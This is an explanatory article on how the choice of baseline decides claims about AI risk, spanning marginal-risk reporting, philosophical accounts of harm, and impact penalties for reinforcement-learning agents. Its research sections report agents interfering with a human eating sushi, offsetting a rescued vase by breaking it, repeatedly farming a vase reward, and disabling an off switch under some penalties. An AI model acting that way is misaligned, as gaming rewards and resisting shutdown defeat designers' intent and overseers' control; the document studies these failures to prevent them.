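# How the choice of baseline decides claims about AI risk and safety

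## What a baseline is and how it enters a claim

A baseline is the state or course of events with which someone compares an outcome in order to measure an effect, a harm or a risk. Arguments about the dangers of artificial intelligence depend on such comparisons, though speakers often leave them unstated. A company reports that its new model adds little danger, a critic replies that AI has made the world far more dangerous, and a minister credits a new law with making it safer. Each of them has subtracted one situation from another:

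$$\text{effect} = \text{outcome} - \text{baseline}$$

People can often observe the outcome eventually, but the baseline is frequently a world that never happened, and two honest people may picture it differently. The claim "this adds little risk" is therefore incomplete until the speaker states the baseline.

Medicine has the most settled habits for using baselines. In a trial, researchers give one group of patients a new drug and a control group a placebo. The drug's effect is the average outcome in the treated group minus the average in the control group. If the researchers give the control group the best existing drug instead of a placebo, the new drug may show no effect.

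Writers on AI risk distinguish absolute risk from marginal risk. Absolute risk is the total probability or expected size of a harm. Marginal risk is the difference between the risk with a given model or action and the risk under a stated baseline. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) explain why companies prefer marginal risk. Catastrophes are rare and depend on circumstances, and there is little evidence for estimating the total risk, but a comparison can be meaningful even when both totals are uncertain. They think the approach is generally sensible. They also list four baselines for the most capable models: human performance, the models of some earlier year, the company's own previous model, and a competitor's model. Two companies can both report a small marginal risk but mean quite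 different things if they use different baselines.

### Kinds of baseline

Six kinds cover most of the claims that people make.

- An earlier state: a runner compares today's time with last year's.
- The present continued: a household thinking of a new boiler compares its cost with another winter of the same bills on the old one.
- Inaction: a passer-by who pulls a child from a pond compares the result with having walked on.
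- Expected or normal conduct: a court asks what a competent surgeon would have done in the defendant's place.
- What another actor would do instead: a shopkeeper who sells cigarettes to a fifteen-year-old points out that the shop next door would have sold them.
- A required standard: an inspector checks a lift against the permitted load.

Anyone can look up an earlier state in the records and a required standard in the rules. The other four baselines usually require someone to model a counterfactual, a claim about what would have happened had something been different. Inaction can also differ from the present continued, though the two are easy to confuse. If the household does nothing, the old boiler may burst, and then its present situation does not continue.

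### One release, three answers

This example and its numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose the yearly risk of a given catastrophe was 1.0% with the technology of 2023 and is 1.8% today. An AI company is about to release a new model, which would raise the yearly risk to 2.0%. If the company withdraws instead, a less careful rival will take its place and the risk will rise to 2.1%.

| Baseline | Subtraction | Effect of the release |
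|---|---|---|
| The world with 2023 technology | 2.0 − 1.0 | adds 1.0 percentage point |
| The world today | 2.0 − 1.8 | adds 0.2 points |
| The world in which the rival steps in | 2.0 − 2.1 | removes 0.1 points |

All three subtractions are correct, so a critic who quotes the top row and a company spokesman who quotes the bottom one may agree on every fact. In every row, the absolute risk after the release is 2.0% a year, or about an 18% chance over ten years. Readers can't work out this risk from the right-hand column.

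The figure of 1.0 point measures the total change since 2023, and 0.8 of that change came before the laboratory released anything. It may be the right number for AI development as a whole, but it is too high as an estimate of what this one release caused.

The figure of minus 0.1 has a different weakness, since it depends on a forecast about another company, often made by someone who works for the laboratory that wants to release. Suppose the rival steps in with probability *p*, and that the risk otherwise stays at today's 1.8%. The baseline is then 1.8 + 0.3*p*, which equals the 2.0% risk with release when *p* is two thirds. Below that probability, the release raises the expected risk instead of lowering it.

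### Three ways the choice decides the conclusion

What a baseline holds fixed can decide the conclusion. In *Harm, baselines, and the worse than nothing account*, the philosopher Immerman describes a patient with a worsening disease whose doctor gives a treatment that slows the decline. The patient is worse off afterwards than before, so a before-and-after comparison makes the treatment look harmful, because it combines the effects of the disease and the treatment. Immerman concludes that a good baseline holds external factors constant. He adds that a second illness caused by the treatment is not external, so the comparison case should leave it out. For a model release, the disease corresponds to everything else that has changed since the comparison date, such as other companies' models or better defences. If the release prompts rivals to hurry, their haste is more like the second illness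 and counts as part of the release's effect.

The baseline's date also matters. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, a review of AI developers' safety policies, separates a pre-AI baseline, which is a world without modern AI systems (often one with 2023 technology), from a post-AI baseline, which includes the most risk-enabling models already available. It finds that developers are inconsistent about which they mean. Under a post-AI baseline, each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. In the invented example, five releases that each add 0.2 percentage points raise the yearly risk from 1.8% to 2.8%, yet each of the five companies can truthfully report a small increase. The review warns that every model can look incrementally safe in this way while the cumulative risk becomes unacceptable. A baseline fixed at 2023 would show the total increase,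 but not how much each company contributed.

The comparison also depends on whose conduct it treats as fixed. The laboratory that claims to remove 0.1 points treats its own behaviour as a choice and its rival's as fixed. The rival may be making the same calculation with the roles reversed. *Marginal risk is BS*, a forum post, objects to the concept of marginal risk on these grounds, calling it an excuse for building dangerous systems because others already do. In the discussion, its author gives the example of three developers, each independently 80% likely to cause the disaster. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.2³, or 99.2%. With one developer gone, it is still 96%. Each developer can therefore say that it adds only 3.2 points, and the three contributions add up to less than a tenth of the total risk.

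The arithmetic is right, but the shortfall is large only when each developer's risk is very high. If three developers each carry a 1% risk, the total is about 2.97% and each adds about 0.98 points, so their contributions add up to nearly the whole total. At low risks, the more serious distortion comes from assuming that a rival will replace any developer that drops out.

### Harm as being worse off than otherwise

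Philosophers trying to define harm have long argued over the same subtraction. On the most widely held view, the counterfactual comparative account, an event harms a person if and only if it leaves them worse off overall than they would otherwise have been. Hanna (2015), in *Harm*, states this formally: an event *e* is overall harmful for a subject *S* if and only if *S* is better off in the closest possible world where *e* does not occur than *S* is as a result of *e*. The closest possible world is the imagined world without *e* that differs least from ours.

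Most of the difficulty is in deciding what "otherwise" means. Eggleston (2025), in *Some Acts Really Harm*, discusses three readings that the philosopher Alastair Norcross rejected: the agent is inactive, the agent is absent, or the closest possible world obtains. Norcross tests inaction and absence with a panel of a hundred buttons. If nobody presses any, a victim suffers agony. Button 99 lessens the agony slightly, button 98 slightly more, and so on down to button 0, which spares the victim entirely. If an agent presses 99, she has benefited the victim compared with doing nothing. Norcross finds that absurd, since she could have pressed 0, but Eggleston disagrees with him.

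They agree about the closest possible world. Suppose a coach with a violent temper chokes someone, and only his anger-management classes have kept him from an even worse assault. If the closest possible world is the one where he commits the worse assault, the choking counts as a benefit. Eggleston concludes that, in general, the more malevolent a person is, the more readily this test counts his cruel acts as benefits. A company's release would also count as a benefit if the company compared it with a more reckless one it had been contemplating.

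Norcross gives up on a single answer and holds that the relevant alternative depends on the conversation. In his example, his father's will leaves him half the estate. He would have received all of it without a will, but he deserved none because of his lack of filial piety, so the will harms him in one conversation and benefits him in another. Eggleston objects that a speaker could then correctly say both that he was right yesterday to call an act a harming and that the act was not a harming. Immerman prefers to repair the account by comparing the act with having done nothing to the person, which makes the choking a harm. For claims about risk, the disagreement matters much less once a speaker names the alternative, because both sides can accept the comparison itself.

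Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turned the account into a quantity that a machine-learning system could use. They make the baseline an explicit input, a default action, and note that the natural default differs with the question: a placebo when asking what a medicine did, standard clinical practice when asking what a negligent decision did. Their measure takes each case separately and counts only the shortfall. If *U* is how well the person actually fares and *U\** how well the person would have fared under the default, the harm is the expected value of

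$$\max\{0,\; U^{*} - U\}$$

Their example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the other 40%, half of whom recover anyway, so 80% survive. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20%. Compared with no treatment, both raise survival by 30 percentage points. But of every 100 patients, treatment 1 saves 30 who would have died and kills nobody, while treatment 2 saves 40 who would have died and kills 10 who would have lived. An average difference can thus hide the people a treatment harms, even when everyone agrees on the baseline.

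The default can be a number instead of an action. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) includes a default utility between 0 and 1 in its model, which is closer to a required standard than to a guess about what would have happened. Some philosophers doubt that there is any fact about what would have happened. Adam Wingårdh, a doctoral student at the London School of Economics, argues in *The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm* (2026) that in most ordinary cases of harm it is neither true nor false that the victim would have been better off without the harmful event. If he is right, the problem is not limited to the unusual cases about buttons and coaches. A forecaster can still assign probabilities to several alternatives, as in the calculation with *p*, but the result depends on the forecaster's model of the world.

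### Describing and judging

Judging what an action caused may require a different baseline from judging whether it was acceptable. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a slave owner who regularly beats a slave and one day proposes to spare him the beating if he performs some task. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on coercion explains that the proposal is an offer compared with what the slave can expect, but a threat compared with how anyone ought to treat him. Even an accurate prediction of what the slave can expect does not establish what the slave owner was entitled to do.

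The same gap appears when someone else would have done the same thing. In a case by Frances Howard-Snyder, which appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, an SS officer named Franz tortures a man to death. If Franz had stayed at home, his colleague Hans would have done exactly the same at the same moment. Franz made no difference to the outcome, but Howard-Snyder holds that this does not make his act any less wrong. The invented laboratory differs from Franz in that its release lowers the yearly risk by 0.1 points if its forecast is right, which counts in its favour. But "it would have happened anyway" does not by itself excuse anybody. Some courts take a similar view. Williams and colleagues give the example of a worker exposed to asbestos at five mines, when exposure at any two is enough to cause the disease. No single mine could have saved him by taking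 precautions, but in some jurisdictions each would still be liable.

Older industries often judge by a limit on absolute risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) cites American aviation, where failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing must not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour, and British nuclear power, where a risk of death above one in ten thousand per plant-year is unacceptable. European transport regulators mix the two approaches by requiring that a new system be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. A fixed limit stops a slow rise from passing unnoticed, but it can fail to determine what should be done. If the limit in the invented example were 0.1% a year, today's 1.8% would already exceed it, and the limit alone would not determine which company had to stop.

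Ten cases follow. The first two concern the penalties that designers use to keep artificial agents from causing side effects, and settings where an agent that does nothing is dangerous. The next three concern the control groups in trials of biological uplift (how much a model improves people's performance at biological tasks), the release of models that anyone can download, and company safety rules that depend on what competitors do. The last five concern forecasts of what happens by default, the effect of one laboratory's pause, the measurement of AI's contribution to AI research, the costs and benefits of regulation, and the proposal to delay superintelligence.

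## Penalising an agent for its side effects

People who argue about AI risk can leave a baseline vague, but engineers who build one into a learning program have to write it as a formula. Between 2017 and 2020 a few researchers wrote down several such formulas and tested most of them on the same toy problems. They found that with a badly chosen baseline, a penalty meant to prevent side effects can cause a new kind of misbehaviour.

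The programs are reinforcement-learning agents, which learn by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. At each time step, the agent observes a state, the whole arrangement of its surroundings, and takes an action. The environment then moves to a new state, and the agent receives a reward, a number the designer assigned to the result. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state, and training searches for the policy that earns the most total reward.

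An agent can cause harm when its reward omits things the designer cares about. Suppose a designer rewards a robot only for crossing a room quickly, and a vase stands on the shortest path. Going around the vase takes an extra second, which lowers the reward, while breaking it does not, so a well-trained robot breaks the vase. Researchers call this a side effect, a change to the environment that the task did not require. The designer could add a penalty for broken vases, but the robot might also damage the carpet or injure the cat, and nobody can list every possible side effect.

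In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, Armstrong and Levinstein (2017) considered far more powerful systems. A superintelligent program with the goal of filtering spam from one account could do so by shutting down the internet. They proposed giving such a program a general incentive to have little effect on the world, instead of listing forbidden acts.

The incentive takes the form of an impact penalty, a term that the designer subtracts from the reward. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the agent's total reward at step *t* as

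$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta \, d(s_{t+1};\, s'_{t+1})$$

Here *r* is the reward for the task, $s_{t+1}$ is the state after the action $a_t$, and $s'_{t+1}$ is the baseline state. The function *d* measures how far the actual state is from the baseline, and β sets the weight of the penalty. A ban on all irreversible acts would stop a kitchen robot from making an omelette, because it has to break eggs. With a suitable β, the reward for the omelette outweighs the penalty for breaking the eggs, but saving a second by walking through the vase isn't worth the penalty for breaking it.

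When an agent penalised for side effects misbehaves, the cause may be the baseline or the measure of distance from it. So Victoria Krakovna, a research scientist at DeepMind, and her colleagues varied the two separately.

### The starting state

The obvious baseline is the state of the world when the agent began:

$$s'_t = s_0$$

This works well if nothing moves except the agent. To test what happens when something else moves, Krakovna and colleagues built a small simulated sushi restaurant. A conveyor belt carries a dish one square to the right after each of the agent's actions, and a hungry human eats it at the end of the belt. The agent earns its reward by reaching a goal square elsewhere. It can get there in the same number of steps whether or not it walks through the dish's square and knocks the sushi off the belt.

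At the start, the agent can still reach many states in which the sushi dish exists. Once the human has eaten the sushi, the agent can reach none of them. A penalty measured from the starting state includes this loss, even though the human caused it. If the agent takes the dish off the belt first, most of those states stay within reach and the penalty is smaller. The task reward is the same either way, so the trained agent removes the dish before the human can eat. An agent with no impact penalty leaves the sushi alone most of the time.

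Krakovna and her colleagues call it interference when an agent prevents changes that it did not cause. Immerman found the same fault in before-and-after comparisons of a patient with a worsening disease. A starting-state baseline can also penalise an agent for harmless changes, such as the movement of a clock's hands, as Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) point out in *Conservative Agency*.

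### Inaction since the start

The natural repair is to compare the world with what it would have become without the agent. Armstrong and Levinstein took as their baseline the world in which nobody ever succeeded in turning the AI on. To give that world a definite meaning, they imagined the switch-on signal passing through an unstable gas that has a tiny chance of blocking it. Call it *X* if the signal gets through and ¬*X* if it doesn't. The AI then maximises

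$$U = u - \mu R$$

where *u* is its ordinary goal, *R* is the penalty for impact and μ is the weight. One of their versions of *R* uses millions or billions of unrelated facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the night-time brightness of the South Pole and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. If $V_w$ is the list of values that these facts take in a world *w*, the penalty is the largest change that the AI's existence makes to the probability of any such list:

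$$R = \max_w \left| P(V_w \mid X) - P(V_w \mid \neg X) \right|$$

They hoped that no program could seize power without disturbing some of these facts. They also capped *u* so that the AI could not make up for a large impact with an enormous gain on its task.

In the gridworlds, small boards on which an agent moves one square at a time, inaction is simpler to define. The agent has a "no-op", an action that does nothing, and the baseline is the state the environment would have reached by time *t* if the agent had chosen the no-op at every step since the start:

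$$s'_t = s_t^{(0)}$$

In the sushi restaurant, the human eats the dish in the baseline world as well, so the agent has no reason to interfere. But another problem arises if the belt carries a vase that will fall off the end and break. The agent earns 50 points for taking the vase off the belt, and the episode lasts 20 steps. The vase breaks in the baseline world because nobody rescues it, so after the rescue the actual world differs from the baseline and the agent incurs a penalty at every remaining step.

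Suppose the penalty for the difference is 0.5 points a step. An agent that rescues the vase at step 2 and then stands still loses 9 points over the next 18 steps and finishes with 41. If it instead puts the vase back on the belt and lets it break three steps later, it keeps the 50 points for the rescue, loses only 1.5 and finishes with 48.5. The trained agent does this. Krakovna and her colleagues call it offsetting, because the agent cancels its own effect after collecting the reward.

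### Inaction for one step

Turner and colleagues proposed moving the comparison forward with the agent. Under the stepwise inaction baseline, the agent compares the current state with the state that would have resulted if it had done nothing in place of its latest action only:

$$s'_t = s_t^{(t-1)}$$

Once the vase is off the belt, the next comparison starts with the vase already off the belt. Standing still then incurs no penalty, while putting the vase back would, so the agent leaves it where it is. The agent also has no reason to stop the human from eating the sushi, because the human would eat it even if the agent did nothing at that step.

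Turner and colleagues also explain what a designer assumes by choosing each baseline. The starting state suits a world that was in good order when the agent arrived. Inaction since the start suits a world that will reach good order through events already under way. Stepwise inaction suits a world in which people and processes keep adjusting to what the agent does, as the humans around a robot usually do.

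The weakness of stepwise inaction is that it doesn't penalise the agent for delayed effects of its earlier actions. If the agent puts a vase onto the conveyor belt, the vase is still intact immediately afterwards, so the penalty is almost zero. Two steps later the vase breaks, but by then it would have broken even if the agent had done nothing at that step. The baseline therefore includes the broken vase, and the agent is never penalised for it. A post-AI baseline for model releases has the same weakness.

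### Measuring the distance

The simplest measure of deviation is the difficulty of getting back to the baseline state. Let $N_\pi(x;y)$ be the number of steps that an agent with policy π needs to get from state *x* to state *y*. The reachability of *y* from *x* is

$$\text{Reach}(x;y) = \max_\pi \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma_r^{\,N_\pi(x;y)}\right]$$

where the discount factor $\gamma_r$ is at most 1. With a factor of 0.99, a state ten steps away has a reachability of about 0.90, and a state that the agent can never reach has a reachability of 0. With a factor of exactly 1, distance makes no difference and only irreversible changes count.

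The unreachability penalty is 1 − Reach($s_t$; $s'_t$). It reaches its maximum of 1 after any irreversible act, so an agent that has broken one vase can break ninety-nine more for free. Krakovna and colleagues proposed relative reachability instead, which averages the loss over every state *s* in the set of possible states *S*:

$$d_{RR}(s_t; s'_t) = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{s \in S} \max\left(\text{Reach}(s'_t; s) - \text{Reach}(s_t; s),\; 0\right)$$

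In a hypothetical room with 200 possible states, all reachable from the baseline, breaking a vase might make 100 of them unreachable, and jamming a drawer might make 10 unreachable. Without discounting, the penalties would be 0.5 and 0.05. The formula counts only losses, so an agent is not penalised for making new states reachable.

Attainable utility preservation, which Turner and colleagues introduced, replaces single states with goals. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary reward functions $R_1, \dots, R_N$ in addition to the reward for the task. Let $Q_i(s,a)$ be the most that an agent could expect to earn under $R_i$, with later rewards discounted, if it took action *a* in state *s* and acted optimally from then on. Writing ∅ for the no-op, the penalty is the total change in these values:

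$$\text{PENALTY}(s,a) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \left| Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing) \right|$$

The agent's modified reward divides this by a scale, the total of the values after doing nothing:

$$R_{AUP}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda \, \frac{\text{PENALTY}(s,a)}{\sum_{i} Q_i(s,\varnothing)}$$

The formula uses a stepwise baseline, because ∅ replaces only the current action. The auxiliary rewards don't have to relate to the task or to vases. Turner and colleagues generated theirs at random, and as few as five were enough to produce careful behaviour. Their explanation is that the abilities to reach different goals rise and fall together. For example, spilled paint gets in the way of almost anything somebody might want to do with a factory floor.

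In their experiments, the agent never finishes the task if the weight λ is above 1. Reaching the goal ends the episode, after which the agent can earn nothing under any auxiliary reward. The penalty for finishing is then as large as the scale it is divided by, so an agent that would earn 1 point for the goal receives 1 − λ.

The attainable utility penalty is based on the absolute change in an agent's abilities, so it counts gains as well as losses. Gains are counted so that an agent is penalised for disabling its off switch. If doing nothing would lead to shutdown, an agent that disables the switch ends up with more options than in the baseline, so a penalty on losses alone would not apply. Krakovna and her colleagues warn that counting gains also discourages changes that people would welcome.

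Both measures have a limitation that no choice of baseline can fix. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) notes that attainable utility and a related method protect the agent's own options, which may not match what others have to lose. In *Low-impact agency*, a review of the field, Naiff and Goel (2023) describe a loophole with the same cause. An agent penalised for increasing its own abilities may be able to build a second agent and let it acquire power instead.

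### Which combinations failed

Krakovna and colleagues tested every pairing of the three baselines with unreachability, relative reachability and attainable utility. They varied the discounting and, for the last two measures, tried counting only losses and counting all changes. These results come from the revised version of their paper, which includes Turner's baseline and measure. Each agent trained for 10,000 episodes, and the scores are averages over 20 runs. The researchers tried eight values of the weight β between 0.1 and 300 and kept the best for each pairing, so a badly chosen weight is unlikely to explain a failure. They scored the agents on what the designer really wanted, using a function hidden from the agents.

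Besides the sushi and vase environments, the experiments included one in which a box blocks the way to the goal. The shortest path pushes the box into a corner, where it is permanently stuck. A slightly longer path pushes it to the right, where the agent can still move it.

| Baseline | Sushi | Vase on the belt | Box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Relative reachability and attainable utility fail | No measure fails | Unreachability fails |
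| Inaction | No measure fails | Five of eight versions fail, one gives mixed results | Unreachability fails |
| Stepwise inaction | No measure fails | No measure fails | Unreachability fails |

The box failures are the same under every baseline, so they come from the measure. Pushing the box in either direction is strictly irreversible because the agent ends up on the other side of it. Unreachability therefore gives both moves the maximum penalty, and the agent takes the shorter path. The sushi and vase failures occur under some baselines but not others.

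A few of the passes are less reassuring than they look. Unreachability passes the sushi test with the starting-state baseline only because the agent can never restore the starting state, so the penalty is always 1 and has no influence on behaviour. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Krakovna called this an artefact of the toy environment. Two versions pass the vase test under the inaction baseline because they don't penalise a reversible act such as lifting the vase, which leaves nothing to offset. The inaction baseline causes offsetting only when the measure penalises the agent for the success itself.

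Turner and colleagues also traced different failures to different parts of the design. They started from a design that passed all five of their tests and changed one part at a time. With the inaction baseline, the agent failed only the test with a vase on a conveyor belt. When the penalty counted only losses, it failed only the test with the off switch. With the starting-state baseline, it disabled the off switch and also blocked a pallet that was moving towards a human, which counted as interference in that test.

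The two sets of experiments agree, so the diagnosis is fairly secure for these environments. But the environments are tiny, and the researchers gave their agents a perfect model of what would happen if they did nothing. Computing relative reachability exactly also requires comparing every pair of states, which is impossible in anything much larger than a gridworld.

### Delayed effects

Stepwise inaction passes these tests partly because the researchers had already corrected its failure to penalise delayed effects. They added inaction rollouts, which predict the sequence of states that would follow if the agent did nothing from some moment onwards. The agent compares a rollout from its actual state with one from the baseline state. If it has just put a vase on the belt, the vase breaks in the first rollout and survives in the second, so the agent receives the penalty for the breakage as soon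 as it puts the vase down.

The off switch shows how large the correction can be. Suppose the environment shuts the agent down unless it disables the switch within two steps, and the only auxiliary reward is 1 point for every step that the agent stays on. If the agent disables the switch at once, it can earn 1/(1 − γ) points, where γ is the discount factor. This is 250 points with the value of 0.996 that Turner and colleagues used. The comparison value is 249, because *Q* is calculated as if the agent acts optimally after the current step, and an optimal agent would disable the switch at the next one. The penalty is therefore only 1. With a rollout, the agent in the comparison case keeps doing nothing and is shut down, so the penalty is substantial.

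Turner and colleagues compared the two predictions at a single future moment. Krakovna and her colleagues took a discounted average over all future steps, so that effects after that moment would count too. If $V_x(s)$ is the value of a state by some standard *x*, such as the reachability of a particular state, they replace it with

$$RV_x(s_t) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k \, V_x\!\left(s_{t+k}^{(t)}\right)$$

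where $s_{t+k}^{(t)}$ is the state after *k* further steps of doing nothing.

Rollouts don't prevent one kind of delayed effect, which *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) illustrates with an agent whose task is to go to a shop. The agent has to open the front door, and if the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase. The rollout predicts the broken vase, so the agent is penalised when it opens the door. Once the door is open, the stepwise baseline includes the broken vase. Closing the door doesn't cancel the earlier penalty and may even count as a new impact, so the agent leaves it open.

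The inaction baseline compares the actual world with one in which the agent never left home and the vase is intact. Closing the door brings the actual world closer to that one, so the agent has a reason to close it. But closing the door is a form of offsetting, which stepwise inaction was meant to prevent, so a baseline that removes every incentive to offset also removes the incentive to clean up.

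A related difficulty, raised by Stuart Armstrong, is that some baselines make an agent's plans inconsistent over time, so that it would give up reward now to restrict its own later choices. In a variation on the door example, suppose the agent compares whole plans with doing nothing from the present moment. At home, its best plan is to open the door, step out and close it again. Once it is outside, doing nothing would leave the door open and the vase would break, so closing the door now counts as a deviation and the agent abandons that part of its plan. If the penalty depends only on the current state and action, as in attainable utility preservation, the agent does not change its plan in this way, but in the door example it never plans to close the door.

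### Offsetting that people want

When Krakovna revised the relative reachability paper in 2019, she thought the stepwise baseline was clearly better than a baseline of inaction since the start. By the time of the AXRP interview, she no longer favoured it. She had come to think that an agent should sometimes offset the effects of its actions. For example, it should clean up the pollution from a power station it builds, and close a door it opened to go shopping.

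These cases differ from the vase on the belt in the purpose of the task. Opening the door is only a means to reach the shop, whereas the purpose of taking the vase off the belt was to save it. A baseline can't express this difference because it describes what would have happened, not what anyone wanted.

Krakovna and colleagues suggest returning to the baseline of inaction since the start and using the task reward to make the distinction. In the vase environment, the designer gave a single reward for taking the vase off the belt. If the designer instead gives 1 point for every step at which the vase is intact, an agent that breaks it loses 1 point a step to avoid the invented penalty of 0.5, so offsetting is no longer worthwhile. The single reward was a poor choice anyway. Krakovna recalled in the interview that, in an early version of the environment, the agent repeatedly put the vase on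 the belt and took it off again to collect the reward each time. She stopped this by arranging the belt so that the vase would move out of the agent's reach.

The proposal is reasonable for a vase, but it is harder for the designer to apply to larger tasks. Daniel Filan, who conducted the interview, raised the case of an AI that invents a cure for cancer. The patients live longer and do things they would not have done in the baseline world. Each of these is a deviation that the agent could reduce by making its cure useless. The designer would have to write the good consequences into the reward, which is nearly as hard as listing the bad ones. Krakovna agreed that this was difficult. She mentioned resetting the baseline when the agent completes its task, but she thought this "a bit hacky" and said she had no good answer.

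Naiff and Goel would instead distinguish offsets by how long ago the agent made the change being reversed. They think a short-term incentive to offset is useful on balance, since an agent that has caused a temporary disturbance should usually put things right. Reversing an old change is more dangerous, because other people may have made decisions that depend on it. Naiff and Goel suggest a compromise in which the agent chooses a policy for a limited period and compares it with doing nothing over the same period. The agent would then have a reason to close a front door it had opened, but it still wouldn't be penalised for effects that appear after the period ends.

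### Keeping future tasks possible

The 2020 paper also starts from a different question, namely why side effects matter at all. Its answer is that somebody may later want to do something else in the same place. If a robot breaks the vase today, nobody can put flowers in it tomorrow. Krakovna and colleagues therefore give the agent an auxiliary reward for leaving possible future tasks achievable:

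$$\text{bonus}(s) = \frac{\beta \, D(s)}{|S|} \sum_{g \in S} V_g(s)$$

Each future task is to reach some goal state *g*, and every possible state is equally likely to be the goal. $V_g(s)$ is how well an agent could do on the task of reaching *g* from the current state *s*. The factor $D(s)$ is 1 when the current task has ended and 1 − γ before that.

On its own, this reward brings interference back, since a human who eats the sushi eliminates every future task that involves it. To prevent this, Krakovna and her colleagues add an imaginary reference agent that has followed a baseline policy, such as doing nothing, since the start. Both agents then set out for the goal of the future task, and the real agent earns its reward only when both have arrived. Let *m* be the number of steps that the real agent needs to reach the goal, and *k* the number that the reference agent needs. The value of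 the task becomes

$$V_g = \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma^{\max(m,\,k)}\right]$$

If the real agent needs 3 steps and the reference agent needs 5, the value is γ⁵, so the real agent gains nothing from needing fewer steps. If the human has eaten the sushi in the reference agent's world, the reference agent can't reach the goal. The value is then zero whatever the real agent does, so the real agent has no reason to save the sushi.

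This construction allowed them to define interference exactly. An interference incentive exists if, without the reward for the current task, some policy earns more from the auxiliary reward than the baseline policy does. They proved that their method creates no such incentive in deterministic environments, where it also gives the agent the same incentives as relative reachability. Avoiding interference is harder when events are random. If a human comes in and knocks over a vase 10% of the time, the agent should let the vase fall in those cases and leave it alone in the other 90%. Comparing the outcome with an average over both cases is therefore wrong, but outside a simulation nobody can tell which case would have occurred.

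In the experiments, an agent without the reference agent took the sushi once per episode, while an agent with it never did. The exact method avoided side effects in every environment where the researchers could run it, but it ran out of memory on a board with three boxes and three coins. On that board, an approximate version using a small neural network caused about one side effect per episode, compared with three for an agent with no auxiliary reward.

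Krakovna and her colleagues say that the baseline policy represents what happens by default and need not be safe. The default may turn out badly, even fatally if the agent is driving a car, but by their definition the agent has not caused an outcome that would have occurred anyway. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) makes the same distinction, describing the baseline in this literature as a reference point for measuring impact, not a value against which to judge performance. An agent with a penalty of zero has changed little, but it may still have behaved badly.

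### Impact penalties since 2025

In *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination*, Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025) considered the same three baselines and chose stepwise inaction, because it penalises each action only once and doesn't penalise doing nothing. Their penalty is modelled on attainable utility but counts only losses. They tested it in gridworlds based on the Chinese story of Sima Guang, a boy who smashed a water vat to save a child who had fallen in.

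In one layout, a vat with a person inside stands in the agent's way. An agent trained only on the task reward smashed through the vat to save time, accidentally freeing the person in 98.7% of episodes. When Tong and colleagues added the impact penalty, the rate fell to 0.3%. The penalty's baseline was what would have happened if the agent had done nothing, in which case the person would have stayed in the vat. The agent was therefore penalised for smashing the vat but not for leaving the person inside. Adding a separate reward for improving other people's prospects raised the rate to 99.8%. In a similar layout with nobody inside, the same agent left 99.2% of the vats intact.

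Some recent work on language-model agents penalises specified harms without reference to a counterfactual world. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) studies agents that do each other favours at the expense of an absent team. A penalty on harmful favours cut the share of risky favours that caused harm from 43.9% to 24.1%. The overall rate of favours also fell, from 77.5% to 70.5%, so part of the improvement came from helping less.

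*RLVP* (2026) penalises agents in system administration and customer service for breaking explicit rules, such as a requirement to check a precondition before acting. Agents trained only on outcomes broke the rules in nearly every episode. With the penalty, violations fell almost to zero while task success stayed high, and the agents took about as many actions as before. This kind of penalty avoids interference and offsetting because it doesn't compare outcomes with a baseline. But it covers only the harms a designer has thought of, and impact penalties were originally meant to cover the rest.

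The older approach is still used in modified form. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) apply a penalty modelled on attainable utility to language-model agents. The baseline is a designated cautious action in each state, which they assume is harmless.

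## When doing nothing is not a safe default

An agent that does nothing in a gridworld stands still and harms nobody, but a driver who does nothing on a motorway crashes. A stepwise inaction baseline measures the effect of a driver's latest movement by comparing the actual traffic with the traffic that would follow if he had stopped controlling the car at that moment. Ordinary steering constantly prevents pile-ups, so it counts as an enormous impact.

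An artificial driver could be dangerous if its impact penalty compares each action with doing nothing from that moment on. In *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures*, Krakovna (posting as Vika, 2020) imagines an agent rewarded for reaching the far end of a straight road. Once the agent has accelerated, the car keeps its speed without further action, and there is a red light and a pedestrian ahead. If the agent then does nothing, the car hits the pedestrian. The collision is now part of the baseline, so the penalty gives the agent no incentive to brake.

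Setting the baseline at the start of the task doesn't always help. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) point out in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* that an agent may take over from a human driver mid-journey, when the car is already moving. They find a similar fault in inaction rollouts, which predict what would follow if the agent took one action and then did nothing. An agent considering a jump can't plan its landing, because the rollout assumes it will do nothing once it is in the air.

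### Substitutes for the idle driver

Another option is to compare the driver with someone who never left the garage. Steering then no longer counts as preventing a crash. But if we apply this baseline to every driver, the comparison world has empty roads, and other motorists count as affecting us because they keep us from driving at 120 miles an hour. The baseline also needs a starting point. In a training episode this can be the first step, but for a person, somebody has to decide whether the relevant choice was to set out this morning or to buy a car.

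Measuring impact against what people expected the driver to do gives more intuitive answers. Other motorists expect him to drive normally, so normal driving has almost no impact, while falling asleep has a large one. But an agent using this baseline needs a model of people's expectations, which are hard to elicit and may not be well defined, since someone surprised by a friend's behaviour may also feel that she should have seen it coming. And if a whole village expects a man to drive home drunk on Fridays, this baseline counts his drunk driving as having no impact.

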